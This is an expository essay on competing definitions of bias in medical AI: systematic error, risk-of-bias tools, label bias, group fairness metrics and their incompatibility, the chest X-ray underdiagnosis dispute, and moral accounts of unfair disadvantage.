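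However, the components are harder to measure than the table suggests. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that noise and bias are usually defined relative to the best possible classifier for the task. Researchers normally don't have that classifier, so they often can't estimate either quantity directly. A hospital can still average the gap between predictions and records, as in the length-of-stay example, but it may not be able to tell how much of a model's total error is bias. Bias is therefore easier to measure in a blood pressure monitor than in a neural network.

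### An average error of zero

Suppose a device measures blood oxygen as a percentage, and doctors treat anyone whose reading is below 90. It reads 0.5 points low for 90% of patients and 4.5 points high for the other 10%. The average error is:

0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 4.5 = −0.45 + 0.45 = 0

The device is therefore unbiased over all patients, but someone in the smaller group with a true value of 87 gets a reading of 91.5 and no treatment. The problem does show up in the mean squared error, which is 2.25. Of that, 2.025, or 90%, comes from the 10% of patients whose readings are too high.

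A defender of the error definition can reply that the analyst should have averaged within each group instead of across both. The bias is then −0.5 for one group and +4.5 for the other, and the definition allows this separate calculation. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) give a real example of errors that depend on the group in *Measurement and Fairness*. On dating websites both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. A separate average for each sex describes these errors well and avoids a single average that would misdescribe both.

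The formula for systematic error doesn't by itself determine whether a device is biased, because someone has to choose which cases to average over. If the cases with errors have no recorded feature in common, the errors will look like random scatter. The choice of groups need not involve justice, since an engineer might sort the readings by finger temperature. In practice, though, people tend to check the groups they already worry about.

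### Bias as a flaw in a study

Medical researchers also use "bias" to mean systematic error, but usually in the result of a study. Woite, Gameiro and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding artificial intelligence in critical care*, quote a definition of bias as "any systematic error in the design, conduct, or analysis of a study". They list selection bias, where the participants don't represent the population, and measurement bias, where an instrument doesn't work consistently for everyone. A drug trial that enrols only people well enough to travel has selection bias, so its result may be too optimistic even if every measurement is accurate.

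Woite and colleagues go beyond this definition. They count unequal access to powerful computers as a source of bias in AI, which may be unjust but is not an error in any study. They also describe an algorithm for predicting length of hospital stay, meant to help case managers get patients home sooner. It predicted longer stays for patients from poorer zip codes, which suggested that early discharge planning might not benefit them. The algorithm never went into use "because of this bias", but Woite and colleagues don't say that its predictions were wrong.

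### How PROBAST+AI judges the risk of bias

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates the 2019 Prediction model Risk Of Bias ASsessment Tool to cover AI. It defines "risk of bias" as the potential for systematic error in the estimate of a model's performance. If a sepsis model catches 80% of cases but a study reports 95% because the researchers tested it on the same patients they trained it on, the bias is the extra 15 percentage points. Bias can also make a model look worse than it is.

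An assessor first states what the model is for and whether the study develops a model, evaluates one, or does both. The assessor then works through four domains: participants and data sources, predictors (the model's input features), outcome, and analysis. There are 16 questions for development and 18 for evaluation. For example, did the researchers define and assess the outcome in a similar way for all participants? Did they prevent information from the training data leaking into the test data? The answers range from "yes" to "no", with "no information" for studies that report too little.

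A "no" answer indicates a possible problem but doesn't determine the rating. The assessor judges whether each domain of the evaluation has a low, high or unclear risk of bias, then judges the overall risk. Suppose researchers never tested a model on patients from outside the original dataset. The assessor might rate the analysis domain as high risk, but can still lower the overall risk rating if the researchers built the model on a large dataset, validated it internally and did well in the other domains.

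The tool rates the "quality" of a model's development rather than its risk of bias. Moons and colleagues reason that while developers are still building a model, it has no true performance for an estimate to deviate from. A badly built model can therefore have a low risk of bias if a careful study measures its performance accurately. They also distinguish bias from imprecision, the wide uncertainty that comes from testing on too few patients.

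Their glossary has separate entries for "algorithmic bias", defined almost as in Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei, and for "fairness", meaning that a model doesn't disadvantage people because of characteristics such as sex or race. To see the difference, suppose a model detects 90% of heart attacks in men and 70% in women. A study that reports those figures accurately has a low risk of bias, so it gives good reason to suspect that the model is unfair. If a careless study instead reported 90% for both sexes, it would be biased and would make the model look fair.

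The two assessments overlap. If a study includes few women, or unusual ones, its figures for women may be misleading, so the tool includes a question about whether the participants are representative. But Moons and colleagues warn that exploring the data may not reveal algorithmic bias, and that the ultimate test is everyday use of the model in hospitals.

### Keeping ethics out of the definition

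In *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023) want machine learning to return to the older meaning of bias as systematic error. They argue that the field treats bias as a matter of fairness and has neglected systematic error, so researchers don't understand where bias comes from. They build on a catalogue of 109 biases in research and describe more than forty potential sources of bias in machine learning projects, from the literature review to publication. For instance, a team that ignores papers in foreign languages may repeat an experiment that has already failed elsewhere.

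Their definition makes all bias undesirable, because every systematic error is something to eliminate. They disagree with researchers who call it a "desirable bias" when a model uses sex differences to choose a better treatment. They say that a real, well-studied difference between populations isn't an error, "no matter how prejudicial or unfair" it is.

This position is clear, but they don't apply it consistently. When they fit other researchers' categories to their own stages, they include "historical bias", which arises even from perfectly measured data when the world itself leads a model to unwanted outcomes. That can't be a bias by their definition. They also claim that removing systematic bias always improves performance. This is false for statistical bias, as the simple and flexible models above show. It is more plausible for mistakes in research practice, such as using a faulty scanner,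 which are mostly what they mean.

In *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, Fletcher, Nakeshimana and Olubeko call bias "independent of ethics" and add that a bias is not necessarily a problem. In Rwanda, an algorithm that detects infected surgical wounds from photographs worked reasonably well for dark-skinned women but would probably do poorly for women with lighter skin. Fletcher and colleagues consider this bias tolerable as long as clinics use the algorithm only for dark-skinned women and its makers disclose the limitation.

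Fletcher and colleagues developed models for diagnosing lung disease in Pune, India, with data from 320 people, and tested them for bias before choosing a standard of fairness. For chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, the AUROC was 0.936 for women and 0.885 for men. Changing the share of women in the training data made little difference. The likely cause of the gap was smoking, since about 55% of the men smoked and none of the women did, which made the women a more uniform group and easier to classify. Fletcher and colleagues then chose equal error rates for both sexes as their standard of fairness and moved the cut-off to meet it. This brought accuracy to about 89.2% for both sexes, which was slightly worse than before for women.

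A person with any moral view could reproduce the AUROC figures, but choosing what to measure involves ethical judgment. Fletcher and colleagues tested for bias by sex and socioeconomic status, presumably because laws and ethical principles already single those out, and they describe bias as an "undesired" dependence on a demographic attribute. They measured a gap between two groups, which is not the same as either group's average distance from the truth.

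### When the label is wrong

The main objection to defining bias as error is that developers rarely know the correct answers, so they measure error against labels that may reflect unequal care. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that medical data contain too few diagnoses for some patients, because of substandard care or because vulnerable people struggle to see a doctor. A model trained on such data learns to miss the same diagnoses, and testing it on similar data won't reveal the problem.

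The formula shows why. If y is the label, an analyst who uses it in place of the truth calculates:

E(g) − E(y) = (E(g) − t) − (E(y) − t)

The measured bias is the model's real bias minus the labels' bias. Suppose 20% of patients in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors record every case in one group but only half in the other. A model that predicts a rate of 10% for the second group matches that group's records, so its measured bias is zero, though its real bias is −10 percentage points. A model that predicts the correct 20% will appear to have a bias of +10 percentage points, so a developer who trusts the labels will choose the model that predicts 10%.

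Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, measured a version of this problem, which they call the "biased ruler" effect. They used breast MRI scans on which both radiologists and an automatic system had outlined the tumours. Their model's outlines were less accurate for patients aged 40 and under than for those aged 55 and over. On an overlap score from 0 to 1, the gap was 0.040 when judged against the radiologists' outlines and 0.056, or 40% larger, when judged against the automatic ones. The bad labels therefore exaggerated the model's bias, whereas in the example above they hid it. When they trained a model on the automatic outlines instead, the real gap grew to 0.066.

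Defenders of the error definition can reply that a wrong label is itself a measurement error. They can say that the definition compares a system with the truth, so a developer who compares it with a bad record has misapplied the definition. Jacobs and Wallach support much of this reply. They argue that many fairness-related harms come from a mismatch between what people want to measure and how they measure it, as when a hospital predicts cost in place of need. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) likewise counts measurement error as statistical bias, including error that is greater for some groups than for others. For example, loan records that cover only formal banks understate how reliably people repay in immigrant communities where informal lending is common.

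The reply is convincing where a better measurement exists. The breast MRI study could measure the labels' error because it had the radiologists' outlines. Those outlines are only the best available standard, since the dense breast tissue common in younger women can hide a tumour's edges from radiologists too.

Without a better standard to check labels against, researchers have to estimate label bias. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) divide the images into parts, train a model on all but one, and run it on the part left out, repeating this until every image has predictions. They then compare how often each group has pixels where a high-confidence prediction differs from the label. The direction of these differences suggests whether annotators drew the outlines too wide or too tight. Parikh and colleagues call the results proxy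 estimates because the model was trained on the same doubtful labels and may have systematic errors of its own. If doctors have missed a disease in one group for decades, a model trained on their records may miss it with high confidence too, and this method would then not detect the error.

The error definition is also difficult to apply when people disagree about what counts as the true value. A hospital that wants to predict "need" might mean how ill patients are or how much they would benefit from treatment, and a model can be accurate for one and biased for the other. Better measurement can't settle which meaning is right. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish disputes about how to measure an agreed concept from disputes about the concept itself, which they regard as disputes about values. The error definition therefore avoids moral disagreement only where people already agree on what the model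 should measure.

Finally, a label can be correct and still record an injustice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that perfectly measured crime data would be free of bias in a statistical sense but not in a normative one, because crime rates reflect society, including how it defines crime. The length-of-stay algorithm may be a medical example. If patients from poorer areas really stay longer, perhaps because they have nobody to look after them at home, its predictions contain no error to correct. In that case, Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski would accept that the algorithm is unbiased, even if its effects are unfair.

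*Conservative AI and social inequality* mentions that such cases could still be called errors on the grounds that the algorithm fails to reflect some fundamental equality between people. For length of stay, the true value might then be how long patients would have stayed if they all had the same support at home. No hospital has a record of that, and treating it as the truth assumes a view about what patients are owed.

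## Bias as a measured difference between groups

Under a difference definition, a model is biased if its performance or outputs differ between groups of people. Most fairness testing in medical AI uses this definition. For example, the 2026 review *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* defines algorithmic bias as systematic differences in a model's accuracy or calibration between groups with different protected attributes. It explicitly excludes bias in the statistical sense. All 35 studies in the review measured bias by comparing groups.

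Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour (2026), in *Bias in AI systems*, go further. They call a system biased if, for some protected attribute, at least one widely accepted fairness metric is above zero:

there is an F such that F(Ŷ, Y, A) > 0

Ŷ is the prediction, Y the actual outcome, A the protected attribute and F the metric. F usually compares groups, but it can also test whether the system treats similar people similarly, or whether a decision would change if only the person's race or sex were different.

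Some authors use the same metrics without calling the result bias. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) gives clinicians a glossary that defines bias as systematic error and puts comparisons between groups under fairness.

### The main metrics, in two groups of patients

Suppose a model screens two groups of 1,000 patients for a disease that affects 20% of the first group and 10% of the second. In both groups it has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

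| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Ill, cleared | 40 | 20 |
| Healthy, flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Healthy, cleared | 720 | 810 |

The most common fairness metrics each require one or two rates from this table to be equal:

| Metric | What must be equal | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
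| Equalized odds | Both of the above | 80%, 10% | 80%, 10% |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value | 67% | 47% |
| Demographic parity | Share of patients flagged | 24% | 17% |
| Accuracy parity | Share of correct decisions | 88% | 89% |

The model passes the first three tests and fails the other three. An ill patient has the same chance of being flagged in either group. But if every flagged patient has a biopsy, a third of the biopsies in Group 1 will find no disease, compared with more than half in Group 2.

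Raising the cut-off for Group 2 could fix this. Suppose the model then flags 60 of that group's ill patients and 30 of its healthy ones. The positive predictive value for Group 2 rises to 67%, the same as for Group 1, but the model now misses 40% of ill patients in Group 2, compared with 20% in Group 1.

The choice of metric depends on the use. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024) suggests equal opportunity where missed disease is the worst outcome. For rapid COVID-19 screening in emergency departments, it cites a study that used equalized odds, because missed cases go unmonitored and false alarms lead to needless tests. Researchers seldom use demographic parity in health because many diseases are more common in some groups, as multiple sclerosis is in women. Conditional demographic parity, a looser version, compares only patients who are alike in some relevant respect, such as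 their other illnesses.

Two further metrics need no cut-off. AUROC parity requires the model to separate ill from healthy patients equally well in each group. Calibration within groups requires a given score to mean the same risk in every group, so that a score of 30%, for example, always means a 30% chance of disease.

### Why no model can pass every test

The conflict between the metrics isn't peculiar to these numbers. If p is the share of a group that has the disease, then:

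PPV / (1 − PPV) = p / (1 − p) × sensitivity / false positive rate

In the example, sensitivity divided by the false positive rate is 8 in both groups. The ratio of ill to healthy patients is 1/4 in Group 1 and 1/9 in Group 2. Multiplying each ratio by 8 gives the odds that a flagged patient is ill, which are 2 to 1 in Group 1 and 8 to 9 in Group 2. If a model flags some ill patients and some healthy ones, its error rates and predictive values can both be equal across groups only if the disease is equally common in each group.

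Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, give the usual condition that when disease rates differ between groups, no model can equalize all three rates unless it predicts perfectly. A model with no false alarms is another exception, though few clinical models come close to this. Its positive predictive value is 100% in every group, so it can equalize all three rates even if it misses some disease.

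A similar result holds for scores. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, credit the incompatibility of fairness criteria to a 2016 paper by Kleinberg and colleagues. It considers three requirements: the scores are calibrated in each group, ill patients have the same average score in both groups, and so do healthy patients. Call those two averages a and b. In a calibrated model, a group's average score equals its disease rate, so:

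p = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If a and b are the same in both groups but p isn't, the equation can hold for both only when a is 1 and b is 0, which means the model gives every ill patient a score of 100% and every healthy patient a score of 0%. More data or a larger network could make the equation hold for both groups only by making the model perfect.

Equal disease rates don't guarantee that a model will perform equally well across groups. Suppose half of one group has a 5% risk and the other half a 95% risk, while everyone in a second group has a 50% risk. Half of each group will fall ill. If a model can learn only these risks from its features, the best possible model will be right about 95% of the first group and only 50% of the second. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) examined several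 ways in which groups can differ and found that the best possible model did not guarantee equal average performance in any of them.

### Whether the definition is too easy to meet

Ahmad and colleagues' definition therefore applies to almost every medical model. The model in the example is biased because it fails predictive parity, and the version with a higher cut-off for Group 2 is biased because it fails equal opportunity. If demographic parity counts as an accepted metric, even a perfect model is biased, since it would flag 20% of one group and 10% of the other. Chance alone can also make a model biased under this definition. Lotfinia and colleagues point out that the gap between the best and worst group is above zero even when a model serves all groups equally well, because each group's figure comes from a limited number of patients.

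Knowing that two models are both biased in this sense doesn't help a hospital choose between them. Under this definition, though, a developer can't declare a model unbiased by reporting only the metric on which it does well. The definition is therefore more useful for deciding what to check than for deciding which models to reject. The audit tool *KAISEN* (2026) takes roughly this approach. It reports several incompatible metrics side by side and leaves the hospital to decide which failures are clinically unacceptable.

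The definition in the mitigation review is narrower, because it requires the differences to be systematic and mentions only accuracy and calibration. It still doesn't settle whether the model in the example is biased. If "accuracy" means the share of correct decisions, the model is biased by one percentage point in favour of the group with the lower positive predictive value. If it means sensitivity and specificity, the groups don't differ in accuracy. A definition based on differences gives a clear answer only once someone has chosen the metric and decided how large a gap counts as bias.

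### The dispute over missed disease in chest X-rays

The best-known argument over such gaps began with Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who define biases as differences in performance for or against a subpopulation. They trained a standard image network on three public collections of chest X-rays, from Boston, Stanford and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and on all three combined (707,626 images from 129,819 patients). Each model scored how likely an X-ray was to have "no finding", and they used the same cut-off for all patients to turn that score into a decision. Their main measure was the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model labelled "no finding".

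In the Boston data, this rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and those on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. In the NIH collection, by contrast, the rates were highest among men and patients over 80, but the figure for the over-80s was based on only 37 X-rays.

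The models generally raised fewer false alarms in the groups where they missed more disease. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence of selective underdiagnosis, because models that were simply worse at reading those groups' X-rays should have made more of both errors. They worried that doctors already underdiagnose many of the same groups and that the models would amplify the pattern.

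They also reported the share of patients labelled "no finding" by the model who were actually ill. This share tended to be lower for women than for men, and lower for younger patients than for older ones. A researcher who had chosen this metric could have used the same models to report the opposite bias, against men and older patients. As in the two-group example, this happened because fewer of the younger patients were ill to begin with.

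Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the dataset could produce such gaps. One reason they give is that disease is more common in some groups than in others. In the Stanford data, 7% to 9% of X-rays from women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% for women under 40. A model trained on these data will tend to give an ambiguous X-ray from a young woman a higher "no finding" score, so using one cut-off for everyone misses disease more often in young women. Developers can correct this by resampling the data or adjusting the cut-off.

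The other part concerns the labels. If doctors had underdiagnosed Black patients, some of those patients' X-rays would be wrongly labeled "no finding". Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random, so the test labels would contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training labels. The test might therefore show no gap for an unfair model and a gap for a fair one. One can trust the measured gaps only if the test labels are mostly right in every group. But then the training labels would be mostly right too, and it is hard to see how the model could have learned underdiagnosis from them. The labels were noisy in any case, because software had extracted them from radiologists' reports. In one check against radiologists, the software's F1 score for "no finding", where 1 is perfect, was as low as 0.76.

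Bernhardt and colleagues claimed only that the experiment couldn't separate bias in the model from bias in the data, not that the models were fair. In a second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers must account for other differences between the groups before attributing a gap to race or sex.

The 2021 paper had already acknowledged that its labels were not free of bias. It also argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when disease rates differ between groups, because patients whose disease goes undetected are at a disadvantage whatever the cause. Bernhardt and colleagues accepted that the harm could be the same, but the remedy depends on the cause. A hospital can move a cut-off, whereas wrong labels probably have to be replaced.

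Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues defined bias as a difference in performance, whatever its cause. By that definition, the models were still biased if differing disease rates caused the difference. The objection about wrong labels is more serious than the one about disease rates, because if the labels were wrong, the study may not have measured the difference correctly.

### What later studies add

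Later work has made the explanation based on the cut-off more plausible, at least for race. Lotfinia and colleagues found that false alarm rates differed by race within a hospital, while AUROC did not, and this also held for 299 further models. Some of these used image encoders trained on race-balanced data, so balancing that data did not remove the pattern.

Lotfinia and colleagues kept the hospitals' data separate. All 552 Hispanic patients in their test data came from Boston, and 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from Stanford, so pooling the data could have made a difference between the two hospitals look like a difference between Hispanic and Asian patients.

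Lotter reduced a gap in underdiagnosis between race groups by choosing separate cut-offs for front-to-back and back-to-front X-rays. Radiographers often take front-to-back X-rays when a patient is too ill to stand. Setting cut-offs by X-ray type has the advantage that nobody needs to know the patient's race.

Using separate cut-offs for each race or sex is more difficult. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that small groups give unreliable cut-offs, the number of cut-offs multiplies with every added attribute, and people don't always report their race consistently. They also doubt that it is ethical to deliberately make the model worse for one group, which equalizing both error rates may require.

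A model can have a good AUROC and still use a cut-off that works poorly for rare diseases. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed how they set the cut-offs for a chest X-ray model, which reduced the share of rare findings it missed from 86.6% to 74.1%. The change also reduced the miss rate in the worst-off groups by sex, age, race and insurance. The model still missed most rare findings, so the cut-offs were only part of the problem.

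Researchers can test whether the mix of patients explains a gap by making the groups more alike before comparing them. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) resamples the test X-rays so that each group has equal weight and the same disease rates. Pfohl and colleagues propose a more general method. To check a model's results for older patients, for example, an analyst reweights the whole population to match older patients on a chosen variable, such as disease rate or risk score, and then compares the model's performance on the reweighted population and on the older patients. If the gap disappears, differences in that variable account for it.

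In tests on US census data, differences in the input features accounted for much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups when a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. They generally did not account for much of the gap when a model predicted whether people had public health insurance.

An explained gap can still be harmful. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method can't always distinguish a gap that even the best model would have from one caused by the model fitting the data badly. For example, a model that saw few training examples of an illness common in older patients, and so does poorly on it, might pass the test. If the data don't represent the patients the model will be used on, both the simple comparison and the reweighted one can mislead, unless the analyst knows how the data came to be skewed. Neither method addresses the moral question of whether anyone should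 have to accept an explained gap.

### Sixty-three metrics for clinical prediction

*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) reports 63 fairness metrics from 42 papers. Of these, 61 compare groups and two concern individuals. Just 19 were designed for healthcare, and only one measures whether a model leads to better clinical decisions.

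Matos and colleagues left the word "bias" out of their search because it was too ambiguous. Their glossary gives it two meanings, a consistent disadvantage to a person or group and a consistent difference between predicted and observed values. Neither meaning is a difference in performance between groups. They call a measure of that difference a "fairness metric" and want it to quantify whether a model discriminates in the social sense.

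Matos and colleagues classify 48 of the metrics as comparing a model's performance between groups, which means checking its predictions against labels. This makes sense if the labels are a fair record. If the labels reflect unequal access to care, Matos and colleagues consider metrics that ignore labels more appropriate, and they recommend conditional demographic parity in some circumstances. More than half of the metrics (33) depend on a cut-off, which researchers often choose without a clinical reason.

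*Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024), another review, found that equal opportunity and equalized odds were the most popular performance-based metrics. But Matos and colleagues rate equalized odds "inadvisable", mainly because it is unclear how to combine two error rates into one figure. They prefer reporting the two rates side by side. They recommend AUROC parity only alongside a check of calibration. This condition is sensible, since Lotfinia and colleagues' models could have passed a test of AUROC alone.

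Critics also object to treating gaps of the same size between groups as equally serious. A gap between AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 may have very different consequences from one between 0.70 and 0.60. Few studies report confidence intervals, so readers often can't tell whether a gap involving a small group is due to chance.

The one metric of clinical usefulness is subgroup net benefit:

net benefit = sensitivity × p − (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) × w

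The weight w is the odds at the cut-off. If doctors act on any risk of 20% or more, w is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so they accept up to four false alarms for each ill patient they find. In the two-group example, the model's net benefit is 0.14 in Group 1 and 0.0575 in Group 2. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of 0, while flagging everybody has a net benefit of 0 in Group 1 and −0.125 in Group 2. By this measure, both groups are better off with the model than with either alternative. Group 2 gains less, largely because the disease is less common in that group.

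Matos and colleagues describe a study that used net benefit to compare models for predicting type 2 diabetes in 477,558 people in the UK. Including ethnicity as a feature increased the net benefit for Asian and Black people. Removing ethnicity to treat everyone identically would have made the predictions less useful for these two groups.

Matos and colleagues favour a minimum acceptable performance for every group rather than insisting on equal performance. If the minimum sensitivity were 80%, a model that detects 95% of disease in men and 85% in women would pass, while a model that detects 60% in both would fail, even though only the first performs differently between the sexes. They still take the remaining gap seriously, because the group that benefits least may be the first to suffer as a model ages. In a ten-year study of models for surgery patients at US veterans' hospitals, a model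 for predicting pneumonia lost more accuracy for Black patients than for white patients.

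## Bias as unfair disadvantage

Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) distinguished the neutral, technical sense of "bias" in statistics from "bias of moral import". *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) notes that they equate the moral kind with unfair discrimination. On their definition, a computer system is biased if it discriminates against some people systematically and unfairly. It discriminates unfairly if it denies people an opportunity or a good, or gives them an undesirable outcome, "on grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate".

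### Why bias must be both systematic and unfair

A bank's loan program would be biased if it regularly marked applicants down for having foreign surnames, because the disadvantage would be systematic and the grounds unreasonable. The program isn't biased if it rejects a reliable borrower because a power cut corrupted her file. Those grounds are unreasonable, but the same thing could have happened to anyone. Nor is it biased if it rejects everyone who missed ten payments last year. That is systematic and bad for the people rejected, but a poor payment record is a reasonable ground for refusing a loan.

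Under this definition, bias must be both systematic and unfair. A harmful glitch doesn't count unless it is systematic, and a program that sorts people, as loan programs are meant to do, doesn't count unless it sorts them unfairly. Requiring unfairness also excludes systematic errors that affect everyone alike, such as measuring all patients' tumours as too small.

Whether a ground is reasonable can depend on what people use the system for. Stinson gives the example of alphabetical order, which Toronto-area school boards used in 2020 to assign children learning online to virtual classrooms. The boards then took longer than planned to hire the teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z waited an extra two weeks for classes to start, and the overwhelming majority of them were Chinese-Canadian. Surnames can act as a proxy for race in the United States too. In the 2000 census, 6.8% of people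 who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people.

Stinson also supervised a university mathematics exam in the room for students with surnames at the end of the alphabet. About 80 students there had surnames beginning with Z, and all but one of them were Asian. The room had the same lighting, desks and paper as the others, so nobody was disadvantaged. Alphabetical order sorted people by race in both cases, but only the school boards' use of it was unfair. Nobody seems to have intended the delay, but Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition doesn't require intent.

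### Preexisting, technical and emergent bias

Preexisting bias, as Friedman and Nissenbaum define it, usually exists before the system does, and people may build it into the software without knowing. A lender passes on this kind of bias when it trains its program on decades of prejudiced decisions.

Technical bias is more varied, and includes screens too small to show every option, misused random number generators, and imperfect attempts to turn an ambiguous concept into a formula. Emergent bias arises during use, typically some time after the designers have finished. For example, a system may give written instructions to people who can't read, or have no way to add new knowledge.

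Stinson considers these types too coarse and gives the example of Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected bumps during car journeys and reported them to a system for allocating road repairs. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so the app failed in its aim of sharing out repairs more fairly. The bias could be preexisting, because phones were already unevenly distributed, technical, because the app needed features that only certain phones had, or emergent, because the designers misjudged who would use it. The case is a good objection to the classification but not to the definition, since one can call Street Bump unfair without deciding which type of bias it has.

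### Unequal benefit without a justified reason

In *Algorithmic bias*, Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei replace "unfairly" with the condition that unequal benefits or harms have no "justified reason". They describe a lender that trains a program on past decisions in which it rejected more women than men. If the women had lower credit scores or more late payments, the lender had a relevant reason. Otherwise, the program learns that gender matters to credit risk and repeats the old bias. This definition requires an analyst to measure the gap and find out what explains it, while a difference definition requires only the measurement.

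A correct explanation of a disparity may not justify it. Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei cite research on an algorithm that showed advertisements for science and technology jobs to men more often than to women simply because it was minimising advertising costs. Although this explanation involves no prejudice against women, they call the result gender-based discrimination, so for them saving money doesn't justify the gap.

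Philosophers have had similar trouble deciding which grounds are acceptable. Sangiuliano's *Discrimination* examines the idea that people discriminate when they disadvantage someone because of a trait irrelevant to their goals. A restaurant owner with racist customers could lose money by hiring staff of a certain race. Race is then relevant to his goal of making a profit, but refusing to hire people of that race still seems discriminatory. Conversely, an employer who chooses between applicants by flipping a coin uses an arbitrary ground but doesn't seem to discriminate.

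Friedman and Nissenbaum's wording can cover the restaurant owner's case, because a ground can be inappropriate even when it serves a purpose. However, they don't specify what makes a ground inappropriate.

### Making an existing inequity worse

Panch and colleagues define bias in health systems by its effect on inequities that already exist. To apply their definition, one has to compare the health system with and without the algorithm. Suppose a hospital's doctors miss a disease more often in poorer patients, and the hospital is considering two models to replace them:

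| | Missed in better-off patients | Missed in poorer patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Model A | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Model B | 2% | 14% | 12 points |

Under this definition, Model A isn't biased because it doesn't add to any inequity, even though it misses more disease in everyone. Model B is biased because it widens the gap, even though poorer patients would be better off with it than with the doctors. Most people would still prefer Model B. The definition is meant to detect harm to health equity, so a hospital that uses it also needs to check separately how often a model is wrong.

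Panch and colleagues warn against treating bias as only a technical issue, because they think this leads to purely engineering solutions. They argue that the inequities behind algorithmic bias also determine who falls ill, who gets care and who survives. One test they suggest is to change a patient's recorded income or race and see whether the algorithm's output changes. If it does, they say, either the algorithm has misclassified the patient or society needs to address a wider cause of ill health. The test can show that an output depends on race, but not whether using the algorithm worsens an inequity.

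Shergill, Durant and colleagues (2025) adopted this definition almost word for word in *Machine learning used to study risk factors for chronic diseases*. From 10,329 records, they selected 20 studies that used machine learning to study smoking, drinking, diet, inactivity or stress at the population level. Following the definition, they looked for bias related to sex, gender, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. They also checked whether the studies considered how well their findings would transfer to poorer countries, and found no substantial discussion of this.

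They didn't check for bias related to religion, disability or sexual orientation, which are also in the definition. One of the 20 studies was about disability and e-cigarette use, but their table lists it only as identifying bias related to sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic status.

Shergill and colleagues found that nine studies discussed algorithmic bias, mostly superficially. These discussions tended to concern misclassification and faulty recall, as when people misremember how much they drank, which are study errors rather than growing inequities. The table lists two studies as having mitigated bias. One left race and ethnicity out of its model of unhealthy drinking because they are often misclassified in health records. The other used a framework that included people's social and physical surroundings to organise the predictors of inactivity. Neither step is evidence that an inequity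 stopped growing, and Panch and colleagues warn that hiding variables isn't enough.

Shergill and colleagues recorded the problems researchers had acknowledged, such as the underrepresentation of some groups in their data. To find out whether an algorithm had worsened an inequity, they would have needed data on health outcomes with and without it. Many of the studies couldn't have supplied this, because 16 of the 20 described models that find associations, which may not have been used on patients. Another review, *Barriers to and Facilitators of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Health Care*, also quotes Panch and colleagues' definition and then discusses inaccurate and unrepresentative training data. Both reviews define bias by the effects of using an algorithm but look for it mainly in how researchers built the algorithm.

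### Arriagada-Bruneau's case against isolating bias

*Bias in the Machine?* (Arriagada-Bruneau, 2026) argues that people treat bias as a separate flaw that engineers can find and remove, and so lose sight of the institutions and inequalities that produced it. The paper calls this the "isolationist problem". People see bias as a property of a dataset or model (ontological isolation), assume that technical knowledge is enough to understand it (epistemic isolation), and correct the technology while leaving institutions as they were (practical isolation). For example, developers can add more faces from underrepresented groups to a face recognition dataset without addressing the exclusion that kept those groups out.

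A reviewer suggested that treating bias as an isolated defect in a product was just part of a general preference for technical solutions. Arriagada-Bruneau replies that this view of bias comes first and makes a technical repair seem sufficient. She cites a study by Degelin and colleagues in which a system that recommended grants remained biased against Black researchers even with balanced data and no explicit markers of identity. The study is good evidence against simple data repairs, but weaker evidence that bias is more than a fault in the technology, since the fault could lie elsewhere in the model.

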